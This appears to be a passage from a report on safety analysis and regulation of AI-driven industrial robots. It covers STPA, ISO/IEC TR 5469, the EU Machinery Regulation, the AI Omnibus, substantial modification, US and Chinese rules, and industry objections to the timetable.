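A safety case covers only the hazards that somebody has thought of. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method developed by Nancy Leveson at MIT, helps people find more of them by examining commands as well as broken parts. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent. They then draw a diagram of who or what commands each machine and what information comes back. For each command, they look for four ways in which it could cause harm. Here they are for a fleet-control command that limits a robot to 0.5 m/s near the packing tables:

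| How the command can be dangerous | Example |
|---|---|
| It is missing when needed | The robot drives past the tables at 1.5 m/s |
| It comes in the wrong situation | The robot slows sharply in a main aisle with a forklift close behind |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The limit arrives when the robot is already 2 m inside the area |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The limit ends when the robot's front leaves the area, while its trailer is still passing people |

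Finally, the analysts look for reasons why each of these might happen, including missing or false information. At the Goonyella mine, a driverless truck restarted with an operator on foot beside it. An analyst examining the restart command might have noticed that the control system couldn't detect someone there, and required a person to confirm that the area was clear before the truck moved. This is easier to see afterwards, because although STPA makes analysts examine the restart, they still have to think of the possibility that an operator will climb down from the cab.

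The method also works for AI agents, since an agent that can reopen an aisle is another source of commands on the diagram. For a VLA model, analysts can examine the movements it produces, since they can't list every sentence a worker might type. Opening the gripper, for example, is dangerous when it holds a heavy item above someone's foot.

STPA gives no probabilities, so it can't show that a risk is small enough. It produces requirements, and the safety case then needs evidence that the robot meets them.

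### Guidance on AI in safety functions

Engineers face a harder problem when a neural network is part of the safety function. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety, classifies AI uses by how closely they affect a safety function. In the example above, the AI is outside the safety function because the learned controller only chooses the grasps, while a conventional safety controller stops the arm. If a neural network distinguished hands from cartons and triggered the stop, it would be part of the safety function, and an error could directly injure someone.

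The report also divides AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for Class I but not for Class II, where engineers can identify additional methods that give sufficient confidence. No known set of methods gives sufficient confidence for Class III. A small decision tree that an engineer can read in full might belong in Class I. A large VLA model would probably fall into Class III today if anyone relied on it to protect people.

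TR 5469 contains guidance but no requirements, so manufacturers can't claim to comply with it as they can with ISO 10218. The successor to TR 5469, ISO/IEC TS 22440, has separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. It comes close to prohibiting departures from the command set. If a machine has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" and can operate with varying levels of autonomy, its control system must not make it "perform actions beyond its defined task and movement space".

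How much this restricts a robot depends on how its manufacturer defines the task. In the Oldenburg tests, OpenVLA often carried out one of its trained tasks when the researchers asked for something else. If the manufacturer had defined the task as "handling kitchen objects", the arm would arguably have stayed within that definition.

Several requirements that apply to all machines address accidents described earlier. A machine must not start unexpectedly when a network connection returns, as the truck at Goonyella did. The person starting a machine must be able to check that nobody is in danger, or the control system must prevent the start. If neither is possible, the machine must give a warning and leave people time to get away. Machines must also record changes to their software and configuration.

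The regulation requires an independent assessment when machine learning with self-evolving behaviour ensures a safety function. A notified body, a testing organisation designated for the purpose, must examine the design, the manufacturer's quality system or each individual machine. If the learned safety system is built into a larger machine, the assessment requirement applies only to that system. The Machinery Expert Group (2026), which advises the European Commission, confirmed in draft minutes from April that manufacturers must use a notified body in these cases.

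Most robots fall outside this category. The picking arm's learned controller doesn't ensure a safety function, so the manufacturer can generally do its own assessment and declare that the arm complies. That is reasonable for the risk of the arm hitting someone, which the conventional safety controller covers. But it also means that nobody outside the company has to check the learned controller for risks such as punctured cans and wrong medicines.

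The regulation's list of definitions doesn't cover "self-evolving". A model that the manufacturer retrains every month with data from the site seems to qualify. It is less clear whether a neural network qualifies if its weights are fixed before the sale. Such a network can be just as unpredictable in an unfamiliar situation, so excluding it would leave out much of the risk.

### What the AI Omnibus changed

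Until July 2026, machinery was also due to come under the high-risk rules of the EU's AI Act. With effect from 27 July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, moved machinery from Section A of the act's Annex I, where the high-risk rules apply directly, to Section B, where only a few of the act's provisions apply.

The Commission must now add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's rules, such as those on risk management, quality management, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. Until standards for these requirements exist, manufacturers may use those written for the AI Act. EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks, says manufacturers should in principle not need a separate conformity assessment under the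 AI Act.

Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, written from the perspective of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), describes a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a pedestrian. The driver brakes just in time, but has no record showing whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault.

The gap is narrower than the article suggests, because the Omnibus also postponed until 2 August 2028 the high-risk rules for AI in products that stayed in Section A. If the Commission meets its deadline, the rules for machinery will apply by then too, although both sets of rules will be a year behind the original timetable. The Omnibus did not change the Machinery Regulation's start date or its requirement for independent assessment.

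The European Union's limits on the use of safety records strengthen the unions' case. From January 2027, a self-evolving machine must be able to record how its safety software reached its decisions, and the data must remain available for a year. But the data may be used only to show a national authority that the machine complies. This provision would give the forklift driver and the workers' safety representative no right to the data.

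### When a change requires a new assessment

If someone makes a "substantial modification" to a machine, the European Union treats that person or company as its manufacturer, with the duty to assess it again. A change has to meet all of these conditions:

- It happens after the machine goes on the market or into service, by physical or digital means.
- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
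- It creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
- It makes additional protection necessary. This can be a guard or protective device that requires changes to the safety control system, or a measure to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

Most of the changes that make up autonomy creep would probably fail this test:

| Change | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| A shift leader widens a corridor from 0.5 m to 0.7 m, within the range the manufacturer provided | No, because the manufacturer foresaw it |
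| The manufacturer's planned update lets line-guided robots choose between aisles | Probably not, for the same reason |
| An integrator retrains a picking arm for new goods, and the existing protection is still adequate | No, because it needs no additional protection |
| A site removes the fence around an arm and adds a scanner connected to the safety controller, which the manufacturer never intended | Probably yes |
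| A workshop fits a taller mast to a mobile robot, which then needs a counterweight | Yes, if the manufacturer didn't foresee it |

The corridor is the most troubling case, because the gap between a robot and the walkway shrinks from 0.3 m to 0.1 m without triggering a new assessment. The definition also doesn't specify when the manufacturer must have planned a change. If a manufacturer thinks of an update two years after the sale, it has planned the update by the time customers install it, but the original assessment couldn't have covered it.

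The regulation closes part of this gap. Before selling a self-evolving machine, the manufacturer must assess the hazards of any evolution it intends and can foresee. An importer or distributor that modifies a product takes on the manufacturer's duties if the change might affect compliance, which is a much lower threshold. A warehouse operator is usually neither, but EU workplace law requires employers to adjust their safety measures when circumstances change, so the operator must still consider the narrower gap.

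An official guide may settle some of the doubtful cases. *Machinery Expert Group (MEG)*, a report by CECE, the European association of construction equipment makers, lists substantial modification among the topics on which drafting of the guide was advancing in April 2026. The compliance consultancy IBF Solutions expects the finished guide in the fourth quarter of 2026.

### The United States and China

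In the United States, no federal agency has to approve an industrial robot before an employer installs it. OSHA has no standard specifically for robots and relies on general rules, such as those on guarding machines and locking out power, and on the general duty clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970. This clause requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm.

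The detailed requirements are in voluntary standards, including R15.06, the American version of ISO 10218. OSHA can still use these standards as evidence that the industry recognises a hazard and knows how to reduce it. Customers and insurers may also demand compliance.

Giving a robot more latitude therefore doesn't trigger a formal assessment under the general duty clause. The employer's duty continues after the change, and OSHA can act if the robot now creates a recognised hazard, though in practice it often acts after an accident or a complaint. New kinds of behaviour are the hardest to address under the clause, because an employer can argue that nobody in the industry had recognised the hazard yet. The chemical industry's management-of-change rule avoids this problem by requiring a review before the change, but there is no federal equivalent for warehouse robots.

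China is writing standards specifically for humanoids. Early in 2026, a committee set up by the industry ministry published a framework for standards on humanoid robots and embodied AI, meaning AI that controls a physical body. It covers basic terms, components, complete robots, applications, and safety and ethics. The framework is a plan for which standards to write, not a test that a robot has to pass.

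The legal force of each standard will depend on its type. A Chinese national standard with the prefix GB is mandatory, while one with GB/T is a recommendation that can become binding through a contract or another rule. The framework doesn't require a new assessment when a robot gains more freedom to act. China's work safety law comes closer to requiring one, because companies that adopt new technology or equipment must understand its safety characteristics, take protective measures and train their workers. A new humanoid clearly counts as new equipment, but it is much less obvious that an update to an old robot does.

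### Objections on cost and delay

European manufacturers have objected mainly to the timing and clarity of the new rules. In *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions* (2025), a group of industry associations asked the Commission to delay third-party assessment of AI safety functions until at least 24 months after official guidance on it was final. They argued that companies, authorities and notified bodies would interpret "self-evolving" differently. Because safety functions are integral to a machine's design, a company that misinterpreted the term might have to redesign much of the machine.

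The associations also wanted more time to meet the cybersecurity requirements. Standards for these were not due until late 2026, weeks before the regulation applies. A separate law, the Cyber Resilience Act, takes effect on 11 December 2027, and companies feared having to adapt their products twice within eleven months. CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026), from the European machine tool industry, warned of major cost increases and a disproportionate burden on small firms.

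ETUC rejected both requests. It considers the regulation clear enough and argues that notified bodies can qualify without finished standards by showing that they have competent staff and sound procedures, including trials on test models. It also pointed out that the guidance was already late, so a delay tied to its completion had no fixed end. If the guidance appears in late 2026, the associations' proposal would have postponed third-party assessment until late 2028 at the earliest. ETUC added that buyers would struggle to tell machines that met the new requirements from those sold under the old ones.

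The manufacturers have the better argument about the meaning of "self-evolving". A company whose neural network has fixed weights can't tell from the definitions whether it needs a notified body, and the answer affects its costs and schedule. But the Commission could answer that question in a page, so waiting two years after the guidance is a poor remedy. The notified bodies have at least begun to coordinate. *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs) related to Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026), from European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery, lists a technical sheet on the two machine-learning categories.

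According to IBF Solutions, an updated request published in March 2026 dropped the AI requirements and dealt only with cybersecurity. The German machine builders' association VDMA had welcomed the idea of moving machinery to Section B of the AI Act, but it found the version under negotiation so complicated that it recommended keeping the original rules unless lawmakers substantially simplified the new version. Manufacturers won't know whether they got the simpler system they wanted until the Commission publishes the new AI requirements. Meanwhile, a company designing a robot today for sale in late 2028 has to plan for requirements that are still unfinished.
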